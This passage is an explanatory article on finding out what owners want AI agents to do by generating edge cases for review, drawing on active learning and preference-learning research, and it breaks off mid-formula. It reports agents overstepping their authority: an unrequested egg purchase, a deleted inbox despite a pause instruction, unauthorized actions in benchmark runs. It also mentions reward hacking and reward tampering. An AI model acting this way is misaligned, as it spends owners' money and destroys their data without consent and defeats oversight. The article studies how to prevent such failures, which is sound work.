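# Finding Out What a Person Wants an AI Agent to Do by Generating Edge Cases for Review

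## The gap between what people instruct and what they would approve

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. People direct agents mostly in ordinary language. They leave out situations that did not occur to them, and they sometimes reject what their own instructions imply when shown a particular case. One remedy is to look for such situations in advance. A system writes concrete examples near the boundary of what the instruction covers, the person judges them, and the system revises the agent's rules to fit those judgments.

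By October 2026 the problem had reached people's bank accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* passed on an Axios report that large US banks were finding customers' personal agents, which the banks had never vetted, at work inside online accounts. Sources at several banks added that agents had taken actions independent of the user's instructions, according to Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. ("Unauthorized" there mostly means that the bank had not agreed. Whether the customer would have agreed is a separate matter, and it is the one that concerns us here.)

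### One sentence and three payments

Suppose an owner gives an AI agent the standing instruction "Do not spend my money without asking." Over the next week, the agent faces three possible payments. The first is a required $3 fee that a site adds at checkout when the agent books a train seat the owner asked for. The second is a $25 lounge pass that an airline's site offers while the agent is arranging a flight, though nobody requested one. The third is a cloud storage subscription that falls due at four in the morning, when the owner is asleep, and the account will close if nobody pays.

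Read literally, the instruction requires the agent to stop and ask about the three-dollar fee. But the owner did request the booking, and the fee is part of its price. An owner who gets a message about three dollars in the middle of a meeting may feel that they had already answered. Another owner who wrote the same instruction would want the message, perhaps because small fees have caused them problems before.

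The lounge pass looks easier, since hardly anyone would read the instruction as permission to buy it. But it is unclear whether the agent should mention the pass at all. "Without asking" can mean "check with me whenever you see something I might like" or "leave my money alone unless I raise it". Under the first meaning, an agent that sends a message about every upgrade available between home and the gate is following the instruction.

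The instruction fails differently for the renewal because it assumes the owner will answer the agent's question, and at four in the morning they won't. The owner might want the agent to pay, because losing ten years of photographs is worse than losing ten dollars, or they might want the subscription to lapse. They might not even count a renewal as "spending", since they signed up for it long ago.

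The owner's seven-word instruction doesn't settle how the agent should handle the week's three payments. If the agent can pay, ask first, or never pay in each case, there are 27 possible ways to handle the week. Read literally, the instruction rules out "pay" for all three, which still leaves eight. If the booking request already covered the fee and the original sign-up already covered the renewal, the instruction rules out "pay" only for the pass, which leaves 18.

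Real agents have made purchases of this kind. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler gave it logins for grocery sites that had credit cards on file and walked away from the computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

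The egg purchase involved two failures. Fowler asked Operator to find eggs and didn't mention buying them. Operator also broke OpenAI's own rule that it must get confirmation before a purchase, as the company conceded. Disobeying a rule is a different problem from following an instruction that leaves a case open. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that agents used by Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, deleted her entire inbox although she had told them to pause and ask for confirmation first. Her instruction already covered the case, so asking her more about what she wanted would not have prevented the deletion.

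It is easier to measure how often agents overstep than why. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 286 simulated tasks in a range of software set-ups, and in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs the agent did something the user had not authorized. The figure does not distinguish agents that ignored a clear limit from agents that guessed wrongly about an unclear one. To score the runs, the researchers wrote down each task's instruction, the criteria for finishing it and the actions that were out of bounds. They could not work out the out-of-bounds actions from the instruction, which is all an ordinary user provides, so they drew on 44 documented incidents in which an agent had gone too far.

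More reasoning by the model barely changed the rate, which was 19.3 percent at low reasoning effort and 19.1 percent at high. Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing did better, at 14.0 percent against 21.6 percent for the rest. This is a correlation, however, and the simulated user had a fixed intent and refused every out-of-bounds proposal. A busy real owner can't be expected to do the same.

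### What was written, what the owner says, what the owner would say

A *policy* is the rule, written or not, that determines what an agent should do in each situation. A *specification* is whatever the person provides to convey the policy, which can be instructions, rules, labelled cases or a mix. In the example, the specification is one sentence long. A *case* is a concrete situation together with an action that someone can judge, such as the agent paying a $3 charge that the booking site adds at checkout. The *reviewer*, here the owner, judges each case by giving a *verdict*, such as allow, ask first or never.

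A *boundary case*, or edge case, is one on which plausible readings of the specification lead to different verdicts. The $3 fee is a boundary case, but looking up a train time is not, because it costs nothing and every sensible reading allows it. Boundary cases exist wherever a specification omits something essential, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this defect underspecification. A *held-out case* is one that the reviewer judges but the system has not learned from. It is used to test whether the system can predict the reviewer's verdicts.

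The word "wants" can refer to at least three things: what the owner wrote, what they say about a particular case when asked now, and what they would say about that case after thinking it over carefully, knowing the relevant facts.

People can contradict their own written instructions within minutes. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports a participant who wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu. It would be odd to hold that person to the written rule, because they had not thought of universities when they wrote it.

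A person's verdict on a specific case can also change. The owner who answers "never" to the lounge pass on Monday may gladly buy one on Friday, four hours into a delay. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which a simulated agent also tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, found that people approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind to which they had earlier answered "never". Some such changes are lapses of attention. Others are not mistakes, because the later case includes a fact that the earlier one left out, such as the delay, and the owner's policy had always depended on that fact.

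A person's *real policy* is the set of verdicts they would give on all the relevant cases after adequate thought, if a stable set of them exists. It may not. The owner may have no settled view on lounge passes, for example, and answer differently depending on mood or how the question is put. In that case, a system that asks about the passes is helping the owner form a policy rather than discovering one.

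### The loop

The method runs in five steps, and usually more than once.

1. **Start from a rough instruction.** The input is whatever the owner types, plus what the system knows about the agent's job and tools. The output is a first specification and a handful of plausible readings of it: "every payment needs its own question", for instance, or "a request covers its own unavoidable costs".
2. **Generate cases.** The system takes in the specification, those readings and any verdicts it already has. It puts out a short list of concrete cases, mostly boundary cases, each with enough detail for the owner to judge. Someone should also set a few cases aside at this point for the test in the fifth step.
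3. **Collect verdicts.** The cases go in, and a verdict on each comes out, ideally with a reason. The reason matters because a bare "never" on the lounge pass could be about this pass, about lounges or about everything the owner did not request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that permission systems let people reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach behind it.
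4. **Revise the policy.** The old specification and the new verdicts go in. Out comes a revised policy that reproduces the verdicts, for example: "Pay unavoidable fees of up to $5 on bookings I requested. Do not offer me extras. If a subscription is about to lapse and I have not replied, renew it once at the old price and tell me."
5. **Test on held-out cases.** The revised policy goes in together with cases that played no part in the revision. The owner judges them, the system predicts the owner's verdicts, and the output is a rate of agreement and a list of misses.

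The system uses the misses in the next round. The fourth step involved a lot of guessing, because the owner approved a $3 fee and the system chose the $5 limit. The new rule covers a $4.50 card surcharge but not a $12 baggage charge, and the owner hasn't ruled on either. The system can return to the second step to ask about boundary cases like these. The next round also needs new test cases, because a missed case no longer works as a test once the system has used it to repair the policy.

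### Three other ways to close the gap

One alternative is to write a longer instruction. Yang and colleagues tested this with 60 requirements across three tasks, such as giving travel advice, on models from 2024 and early 2025. When a prompt left a requirement out, the models still met it reliably in 41.1 percent of cases, but in only 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances. All three payments in the running example involve conditional requirements. Performance fell by as much as 19 percent as the list of requirements grew, so writing everything down did not fix the problem.

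Newer models can probably follow more rules at once, so that drop may well have shrunk. The deeper problem is that the owner can't write a clause about renewals at four in the morning without first thinking of that case. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no user can list every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals come up once the work is under way.

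A second alternative is to have the owner label random examples of the agent's ordinary work. If one action in fifty involves a payment the owner might dispute, a hundred random examples contain about two such payments, and the other ninety-eight labels only confirm that the agent may do routine things like read a timetable. But random examples show how often the agent goes wrong in normal use, which deliberately awkward cases cannot, and they don't depend on the system's ability to imagine what might be awkward. They therefore suit the fifth step better than the second.

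The agent can instead ask before every action. Wang and colleagues found some form of run-time approval in 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined. The big advantage is that the owner judges the actual situation, with the actual price on the screen, while the loop relies on imagined ones. The weakness is that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue.

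Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and announces that an automatic check will replace most of them. In an accompanying experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine ones, and 13.6 percent caught it. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. These figures come from a company with a product to promote, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Lower stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, though. A steady run of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating it as a stable preference.

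The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted for approval. This suggests that people do exercise judgment when the questions are few and important, which the loop depends on, although plans may just be wrong more often than single commands.

Commercial products offer little between the two extremes. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the usual alternative to constant requests is an AI guardrail that users cannot always control. Such a check can stop a deletion that almost nobody would want, but it cannot account for whether a particular owner likes airport lounges unless somebody has asked. The loop keeps run-time approval, because "ask first" is one of the possible verdicts. It is meant to establish when the owner would want to be asked, and what the agent should do when the owner is asleep.

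### Where the method comes from

This method draws on three traditions that developed largely separately. In constitution drafting, people write principles to train or guide an AI model. Drafters have had to deal with many reviewers who disagree, and some use cases to find wording that a group can accept. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what users need, has long used concrete scenarios to draw out those needs, including ones users cannot state or have not foreseen. In active preference learning, a part of machine learning, the system chooses which questions to ask about a person's preferences, so that the reviewer doesn't spend time on answers it can already predict.

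## Choosing which case to ask about

An owner may lose patience after a dozen questions about payments, so a system that asks questions has to choose them well. Methods for choosing questions come from active learning, which includes active preference learning. In ordinary supervised learning, people label a set of examples, often selected at random, and the algorithm learns from that set. An active learner picks the examples itself and uses each answer to decide what to ask next.

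*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the gain with a program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. The program sorted 81 percent of posts correctly when it chose which 30 posts to have labeled, compared with 73 percent when the 30 were picked at random. That gain is modest, but choosing the cases can save an enormous number of labels for some kinds of rule and none for others. An owner's views on something as ordinary as fees can include both kinds.

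### Halving the possibilities

Suppose the owner who told the agent not to spend money without asking will let it pay unavoidable booking fees up to some limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 64. The agent must ask about any higher fee. Each possible limit is a *hypothesis*, a candidate policy consistent with what the owner has said so far, so there are 64 hypotheses at the start. Researchers call the set of hypotheses that are still consistent with the owner's answers the *version space*.

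A *query* is one case or question the system puts to the reviewer, such as "The site adds a required fee of $33. May the agent pay it without asking?" A yes rules out every limit below $33, and a no rules out every limit from $33 up. Either way, 32 hypotheses remain. Suppose the owner's limit is $12. The no to $33 leaves limits of $1 to $32, and a no to $17 leaves $1 to $16. A yes to $9 leaves $9 to $16, a no to $13 leaves $9 to $12, a yes to $11 leaves $11 and $12, and a yes to $12 leaves only $12.

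Six yes-or-no answers are always enough, because halving 64 possibilities six times leaves one, whereas five answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities. A system that went up a dollar at a time would need about 32 questions on average.

The advantage grows with the precision required. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), compared the two ways of learning a threshold like this one. To get a rule that errs on at most 1 percent of cases, a learner needs labels for on the order of a hundred randomly chosen cases. An active learner can take a hundred unlabelled cases, sort them by size and find the point where the answers change using about seven labels.

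The same idea applies to real policies, which have more parts than one number. The strategy is to ask about the case on which the surviving hypotheses, weighted by plausibility, split most evenly. It is *greedy*, in that it looks only one question ahead. Dasgupta proved that with N equally likely hypotheses, it needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best possible strategy. For 64 hypotheses that is a factor of about 17, which is a weak guarantee, although for the fee limit greedy halving is the best possible strategy. The gap can be larger when some hypotheses are much likelier than others. Dasgupta constructed sets of hypotheses on which the best strategy averages fewer than three questions while the greedy one needs more and more as the set grows. The greedy strategy can miss questions that split the hypotheses unevenly now but lead to much better questions later.

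What the hypotheses disagree about also matters. The last two of the six answers above only distinguished between limits of $9, $10, $11 and $12. A second paper by Dasgupta, *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), measured the distance between two rules as the share of cases on which they give different answers. By that measure, limits of $40 and $41 are the same rule for an agent that never encounters a $41 fee. A system that knows roughly which fees its agent encounters can stop asking questions once all the remaining rules are close together, even if there are dozens of them.

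### When some of the answers are wrong

Halving depends on every answer being right, but people sometimes misread questions or tap the wrong button. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, all six answers are right only 53 percent of the time. Early mistakes do the most damage. If the owner with the $12 limit accidentally says yes to $33, the system discards the true limit and settles on $33, even if the next five answers are correct.

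Information theory puts a price on these errors. The *entropy* of a yes-or-no answer measures how unpredictable it is. An answer that is yes with probability p has an entropy, in bits, of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Picking out one of 64 equally likely limits takes 6 bits. A reliable answer to a well-chosen question supplies one bit. An answer that is wrong a tenth of the time supplies at most 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. (The match with the 53 percent above is a coincidence.) Six divided by 0.53 is 11.3, so the owner has to answer at least about 12 questions. One wrong answer in ten nearly doubles the work.

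*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the general result that searching among n possibilities with error rate p takes about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) questions on average, and that some strategies can get down to this number when n is large. This is because the search is the same problem as sending a message over a noisy telephone line, where the owner's limit is the message and each answer is one use of the line.

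Twelve answers is the minimum, and being confident in the result takes more. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound that includes an added term for the chance of error the searcher will accept. With the example's numbers, the bound is about 14 answers for 95 percent confidence and about 16 for 99 percent. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for very large searches.

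To use noisy answers well, the system has to weigh hypotheses instead of deleting them. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits Horstein with the standard scheme, which keeps a probability for every possible limit and always asks about the median. After a no to $33, limits of $33 and above keep a tenth of the total probability, in case the answer was a mistake. The next question is therefore about $19, instead of the $17 that plain halving would choose. If later answers keep pointing to a higher limit, the higher limits regain probability and the system recovers from the mistake.

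Treating an owner's errors as random is convenient but unrealistic. An owner whose limit is around $12 will hardly ever approve a $60 fee by accident but may well waver over $13. Asking about $13 again won't produce an independent answer either, since the owner remembers the last one. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) handles a more realistic version, in which the chance of a yes changes steadily along the scale and the search is for the point where it crosses a chosen level. Someone has to choose that level, because the mathematics doesn't determine which one defines the owner's limit. The fee that the owner would approve nine times in ten is a more cautious limit than the fee they would approve half the time.

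### Scoring a question by what it would teach

An *acquisition function* is a score for how useful it would be to ask about a given case. The most principled one in common use is *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Computed directly, this is laborious, because the system has to imagine every possible answer to every candidate case and update all its beliefs each time. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged the formula so that it involves only the answers:

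expected gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis

The entropy of the predicted answer measures how uncertain the owner's answer is when all hypotheses are considered together. The system also calculates how uncertain the answer would be if each hypothesis were true, and averages the results. Subtracting this average from the entropy gives the part of the uncertainty that an answer can clear up.

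Here are four possible first questions for the owner, using the same 10 percent error rate as before. The fourth is about the $25 lounge pass, for an owner whose answer would depend on their mood.

| Case | Predicted chance of a yes | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy under each hypothesis | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fee of $33 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
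| Required fee of $49 | 30% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Required fee of $2 | 89% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Lounge pass, decided by mood | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The $33 fee scores highest, as halving would suggest. When answers contain no errors, the formula is equivalent to halving, because the average entropy is zero and an even split gives the largest gain. The $2 fee scores almost zero because nearly every hypothesis predicts the same answer.

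The system is as unsure about the owner's answer on the lounge pass as it is about the $33 fee. But every hypothesis gives a yes on the lounge pass a 50% chance, so neither answer would change the system's beliefs. A simpler score, which favors whichever case the model is least certain about, would rate the two cases equally. Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations in which scores of that sort keep selecting noisy cases. With such a score, the system would repeatedly ask the owner about lounge passes.

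That zero depends on the system's starting hypotheses, though. Suppose it also considers the possibility that the owner always refuses lounge passes, and gives this the same weight as the coin-flip hypothesis. An answer is now worth about 0.31 bits, because a single yes would rule out "always refuses". If the answers do turn out to vary with mood, the system can conclude that the right policy for lounge passes is probably "ask first". A system whose hypotheses all assume the owner has a settled view can't reach that conclusion, and will mistake a random answer for a rule.

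Another weakness is that the score measures how many bits of information an answer provides but ignores how much that information matters. If the odds are the same, asking whether the agent may pay $3 scores the same as asking whether it may close an account. Houlsby and colleagues contrast their approach with the decision-theoretic one, which picks the question whose answer is expected to most reduce the losses from acting wrongly. That is closer to what an owner cares about, but it is much harder to compute and requires someone to specify in advance how bad each mistake would be.

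### Comparisons in place of verdicts

Much of the research on learning preferences asks people which of two courses of action they prefer, rather than whether either is acceptable. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to driving. People find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre, and harder still to score one, but they can watch two short simulated drives and pick the one they prefer. The system uses these choices to estimate a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour. It generates each pair of drives itself, aiming to rule out as much of the space of candidate formulas as possible. This applies the halving strategy to infinitely many hypotheses.

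Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives two identical options the highest possible score. The person has to pick one at random, and the formula wrongly counts that randomness as progress. Near-identical options score almost as high. For a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, an ideal halving question is whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody can see the difference. Expected information gain gives identical options the lowest score because, as with the lounge pass, the answer would reveal nothing about what the person wants.

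Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in a shuffled order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the result fits the theory closely and suggests that a good acquisition function reduces both the number of questions and the effort of answering them.

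The same work gives a rule for when to stop. It subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the information the question is expected to provide, and stops when the result is negative for even the best available question. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, after that point, no series of further questions could be expected to provide enough information to outweigh its total penalty, because information has diminishing returns. The penalty has to be in bits, so somebody must decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth.

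Comparisons work less well for an agent's permissions than for driving styles. An owner can prefer the $12 baggage charge to the $25 lounge pass but want the agent to pay for neither, so a ranking doesn't show which actions the owner would allow. To find that out, the system would have to include "do nothing and ask me" as an option, which would turn the comparison into a verdict on whether the agent may act.

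In both formats, the scores assume that the system asks one question at a time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that each query uses the information from all the previous ones, so they have to come in sequence. An owner would rather review a short list all at once. But *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, warns that simply taking the cases with the top few scores will produce a list of near-duplicates. A system that asks in lists therefore has to score each list as a whole. In the fee example with reliable answers, questions about $32, $33 and $34 each provide almost a full bit alone but only 1.2 bits together, while questions about $17, $33 and $49 provide two bits together.

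### The narrow exception

Halving works for the fee limit because some case always splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. The owner might instead let the agent pay every necessary fee except those charged by one company, with which the owner has a long-running dispute. If the agent deals with 50 companies equally often, the exception covers a share e = 1/50, or 2 percent, of its cases. The system allows for the possibility of such an exception but has no information about which company it concerns.

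Each case involves one company, so when the owner approves a fee, the system can rule out only that company. No single question can rule out half of them. The system therefore needs about 50 answers, or about 1/e, to be certain.

A proof in Dasgupta's 2005 paper uses one rule that labels every case yes and 1/e rules that each label a single slice of the cases no. The slices don't overlap, and each contains a share e of the cases. Each query can distinguish the all-yes rule from at most one of the others. Even a 50% chance of finding a slice labelled no, if there is one, requires queries in about half of the slices. Dasgupta showed that telling these rules apart takes on the order of 1/e labels whatever the strategy, so active learning does no better here than asking about cases at random.

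A better acquisition function would not help, because no available question is very informative. With 50 possible exceptions and the possibility of none, the most informative first question yields about 0.14 bits, and expected information gain already measures this correctly.

The hard part is finding an exception in the first place. Suppose the owner objects to a band of cases, such as payments between two and five in the morning. Once the system has found one refusal inside the band, it can locate both edges in a handful of questions by repeatedly halving the range in which each edge could lie. The wider the band, the sooner a random question is likely to land in it. The system therefore finds broad exceptions quickly but needs the most questions to find rare ones, which the person is also less likely to have thought of when writing the instruction.

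Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, argue that results of this type have made people too pessimistic. They distinguish the number of labels a learner needs to find a good rule from the number it needs to prove that the rule is good. If the owner has no exceptions, a system that assumes none is right before it asks any questions, but it can't know that until it has checked all 50 companies. They proved that, for a very wide range of problems, the number of labels needed to find a good rule grows more slowly than 1/e as the target gets stricter, and often far more slowly.

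This correction is valid, but it helps the owner less than it seems to. In the paper's own example, the learner asks at random until it hits the exceptional region, and how long that takes still depends on how wide the region is. The owner with the disputed company needs dozens of questions under either analysis. Someone about to hand over a payment card would presumably want the kind of assurance that still takes many questions to get.

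These proofs also assume that one of the candidate rules fits every verdict, but a short rule about a real person is unlikely to do that. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) drops this assumption. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests, much like a written permission policy. The paper includes an algorithm that aims for an error no more than 1 + ε times that of the best available tree. For example, if the best tree misjudges 4 percent of cases and ε is 0.5, the algorithm's tree may misjudge up to 6 percent.

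The 1/e limit applies to verdicts on single cases, so one way around it is to ask a different kind of question. Asking "Is it one of these 25 companies?" halves the possibilities, and six such questions would identify the disputed company. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes *membership queries*, which ask whether one item belongs to the unknown set, from *equivalence queries*, which present a whole candidate set and ask whether it is correct. Showing the owner the complete rule and asking "Is this right?" is an equivalence query. It could expose the disputed company in one step if the owner thinks of that company while reading the rule, but an owner who was good at that would have written the exception into the instruction.

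The other solution is to find unusual cases that do split the hypotheses. Dasgupta's 2005 paper includes a construction in which mixing a small proportion of a second kind of case in with the ordinary ones reduces the number of labels needed to a handful. For the owner, such a case might be a single invoice that bundles the fees of 25 companies. A refusal would show that the disputed company is among them. An agent could work for years without seeing such an invoice, so a system that only searches real cases would need an enormous supply of them to find one, whereas a system that generates cases could make one up.

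### Real cases or invented ones

Settles distinguishes *pool-based* learning, where the system chooses among existing cases, from *query synthesis*, where it creates new ones. For a payments agent, the pool would be a log of past transactions. These cases are realistic and easy for the owner to recognise, but they cover only what has already happened, so the system couldn't ask about a subscription that lapses at four in the morning if the agent had never come across one.

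Invented cases have the opposite problem. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images fell between characters, which made them the most informative for the network, but people could not recognise any symbol in them. Dasgupta's 2004 paper adds that even a readable invented case may be of little use if it is far from anything the system will handle in practice.

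Synthesizing queries works well when no human has to read them. Settles describes a robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, spending a hundredth as much on materials as randomly generated experiments would have required. The result of each experiment was whether the yeast grew, so no person had to make sense of the query. With a human reviewer, the system has to look for cases that are both informative and sensible, and these aims conflict.

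### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a system around this tension in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The system, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), predates language-model agents by several years, and its agents steer dots and toy racing cars. Its parts are still worth describing in order, because a system that invents cases about payments would need an equivalent of each.

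ReQueST first trains a generative model of the world on data from an agent moving at random, with no human watching. The model can produce new *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions, and estimate how likely any trajectory is. ReQueST uses this likelihood as a proxy for realism.

ReQueST then models what the user wants with four small neural networks. Each network classifies every step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST averages their outputs and turns the result into a reward. In one task, a good step is worth 1, an unsafe step −10 and a neutral step 0. The networks learn from the same labels but start from different random settings, so they tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and can disagree elsewhere. Researchers call such a group an *ensemble*, and it serves as a small sample of hypotheses about what the user wants.

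Reddy and colleagues would ideally have chosen queries by their *value of information*, which is how much the user's answer would improve the final agent's performance. But calculating this is intractable and requires knowing where the agent will eventually operate. They instead used four acquisition functions, each of which produces its own trajectory for the user to label.

- The uncertainty score favours trajectories on which the four networks disagree. For the payments agent, this might be a $12 baggage charge, when the owner has so far ruled only on $3 and $60.
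- The high-reward score favours whatever the current model rates best. The point is to catch mistakes that a reward-seeking agent would exploit, a failure known as reward hacking. The owner would see the payment that the draft policy approves most confidently.
- The low-reward score favours whatever the model rates worst, so that the user can confirm what counts as unsafe and the training data contain enough examples of it.
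- The novelty score favours trajectories far from anything the user has labelled, whatever the model predicts for them. If all the questions so far concerned fees, this could be a refund or a deposit.

The uncertainty score used by Reddy and colleagues equals information gain when the four networks are treated as the hypotheses, although they present it as a simple heuristic and mention information gain as an alternative they did not test. Their formula averages the divergence of each network's prediction from the group's, which equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The score is therefore zero when all four networks confidently predict a coin flip, as it should be. But if the networks share a blind spot, they will agree there too, and the score will be low. Such uncertainty estimates are also unreliable early on, which is one reason for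 the novelty score.

The last ingredient is the balance between informative and realistic. ReQueST searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four scores, p(τ) is the likelihood under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. At λ = 0 the search can produce scenes that make no sense to the user. At high values it sticks to scenes so ordinary that they teach little. The user labels every step of the resulting trajectories, the networks retrain, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the model shows as good and as bad. There is another natural sign that it is time to stop, which is that the "uncertain" cases start to look ambiguous to the user as well. Only then does an agent act on the learned rewards.

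The experiments used simulated users, programs that labelled each step correctly according to a fixed reward function. In the navigation task, a dot must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. During training it starts in one corner, far from the trap, and in the test it starts in the opposite corner, close to it. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100 percent of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. With the comparison methods, the simulated users labelled only trajectories that an agent had travelled in the training environment. These methods never learned of any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

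Those numbers overstate ReQueST's advantage. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that the trap would rarely appear in the training environment, and they describe part of it as a sanity check. When they tested in the same conditions as they trained, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse, because real trajectories were then more relevant. Its advantage comes from asking about situations the agent hasn't been in. The owner needs to do the same before the first four-in-the-morning renewal, so the result is relevant even if its size means little.

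Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with a baseline that drew random trajectories from the same world model, without any acquisition function. The baseline learned more slowly than ReQueST in the navigation task and in a digit-recognition task, and it did clearly worse in a car-racing game. Choosing which cases to ask about therefore helped beyond the benefit of being free to invent them.

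No single setting worked best for every task. The best λ was zero for navigation, intermediate for digit recognition, and as high as possible for car racing, where unrealistic scenes were hard to interpret. Dropping the uncertainty score hurt performance in navigation and digit recognition. Dropping the low-reward score hurt most in car racing, where unsafe moments are rare unless the system searches for them. Novelty queries helped early in digit recognition but hindered it later. In navigation, the high-reward queries exposed an error. The model had learned from a few early labels that if the goal was up and to the right, going further in that direction was even better. The error went away after the simulated user labelled those far-off states neutral.

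### ReQueST with human raters

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with paid contractors, who, unlike simulated users, can get bored or misread a blurry picture. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional, first-person world without falling off a cliff. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the world to supply data for the world model. Two rounds of feedback on imagined clips then took 10 hours. The raters drew a curve under each clip to show how the reward should rise and fall, instead of sorting steps into three categories as before.

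The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement-learning agent. The standard agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning to avoid the edge. All of the falls in ReQueST's training were slips by contractors while they explored. In a second world, the agent could tamper with its own reward by bumping into a pair of blocks. The standard agent did little besides this, and only ReQueST's agent could do the task.

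Rahtz and colleagues chose queries much more simply, using neither the uncertainty score nor the novelty score. They started with 500 clips of random behaviour, then used 200 that the system had optimised for very high or very low predicted reward. The agent's performance levelled off at around 250 rated clips.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers told the contractors what to reward, instructing them to draw the curve higher as the agent approached an apple and below zero near an edge or a block. The experiment shows that people can judge invented scenes accurately enough to train an agent, but it doesn't show that invented scenes can bring out a preference the researchers didn't already know, which is what the owner of a payments agent needs.

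Rahtz and colleagues also observe that the method relies to some extent on near misses. An agent can approach the edge of a cliff, and a rater can mark the approach as bad. But a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant. Payments are more like the cup because money can't be nearly sent, so a system can't rely on near misses to learn that a payment is forbidden and has to ask about the payment itself.

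The simulator took sixteen times as many hours as the feedback. For an agent that works in text, most of that work should be unnecessary, since a language model can describe a baggage charge or a lapsing subscription without special training. The choice of which case to ask about still matters. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) found in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* that GPT-4, on its own, asked relevant questions that weren't very informative. They had it propose eight yes-or-no questions at a time, judge which products each answer would fit, and ask the question with the lowest expected remaining entropy.

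The test consisted of 150 shopping tasks, each with ten similar products, and a second copy of GPT-4 played a shopper who wanted one of them. Three questions with the selection step led to better choices than four without it. Identifying one product out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, so even perfect questions can't guarantee the right product in fewer than four, which left little room for further improvement. Each answer either fits a product or rules it out, so the score favors questions that split the remaining products most evenly. It doesn't account for a shopper who would have answered at random.

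## Letting a language model write the questions

A language model can write the candidate questions that an acquisition function scores. In the simplest approach, the model also chooses which question to ask. A developer tells the model what it needs to find out, gives it the answers so far, and prompts it for the most informative next question. Li and colleagues named this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE, and tested it in an experiment with 388 people.

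### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Let f stand for the person's own decisions, s for the specification that the questioning produces, and f̂(s) for the decisions a model predicts after reading s. The goal is a way of questioning that makes this sum as small as possible, averaged over people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

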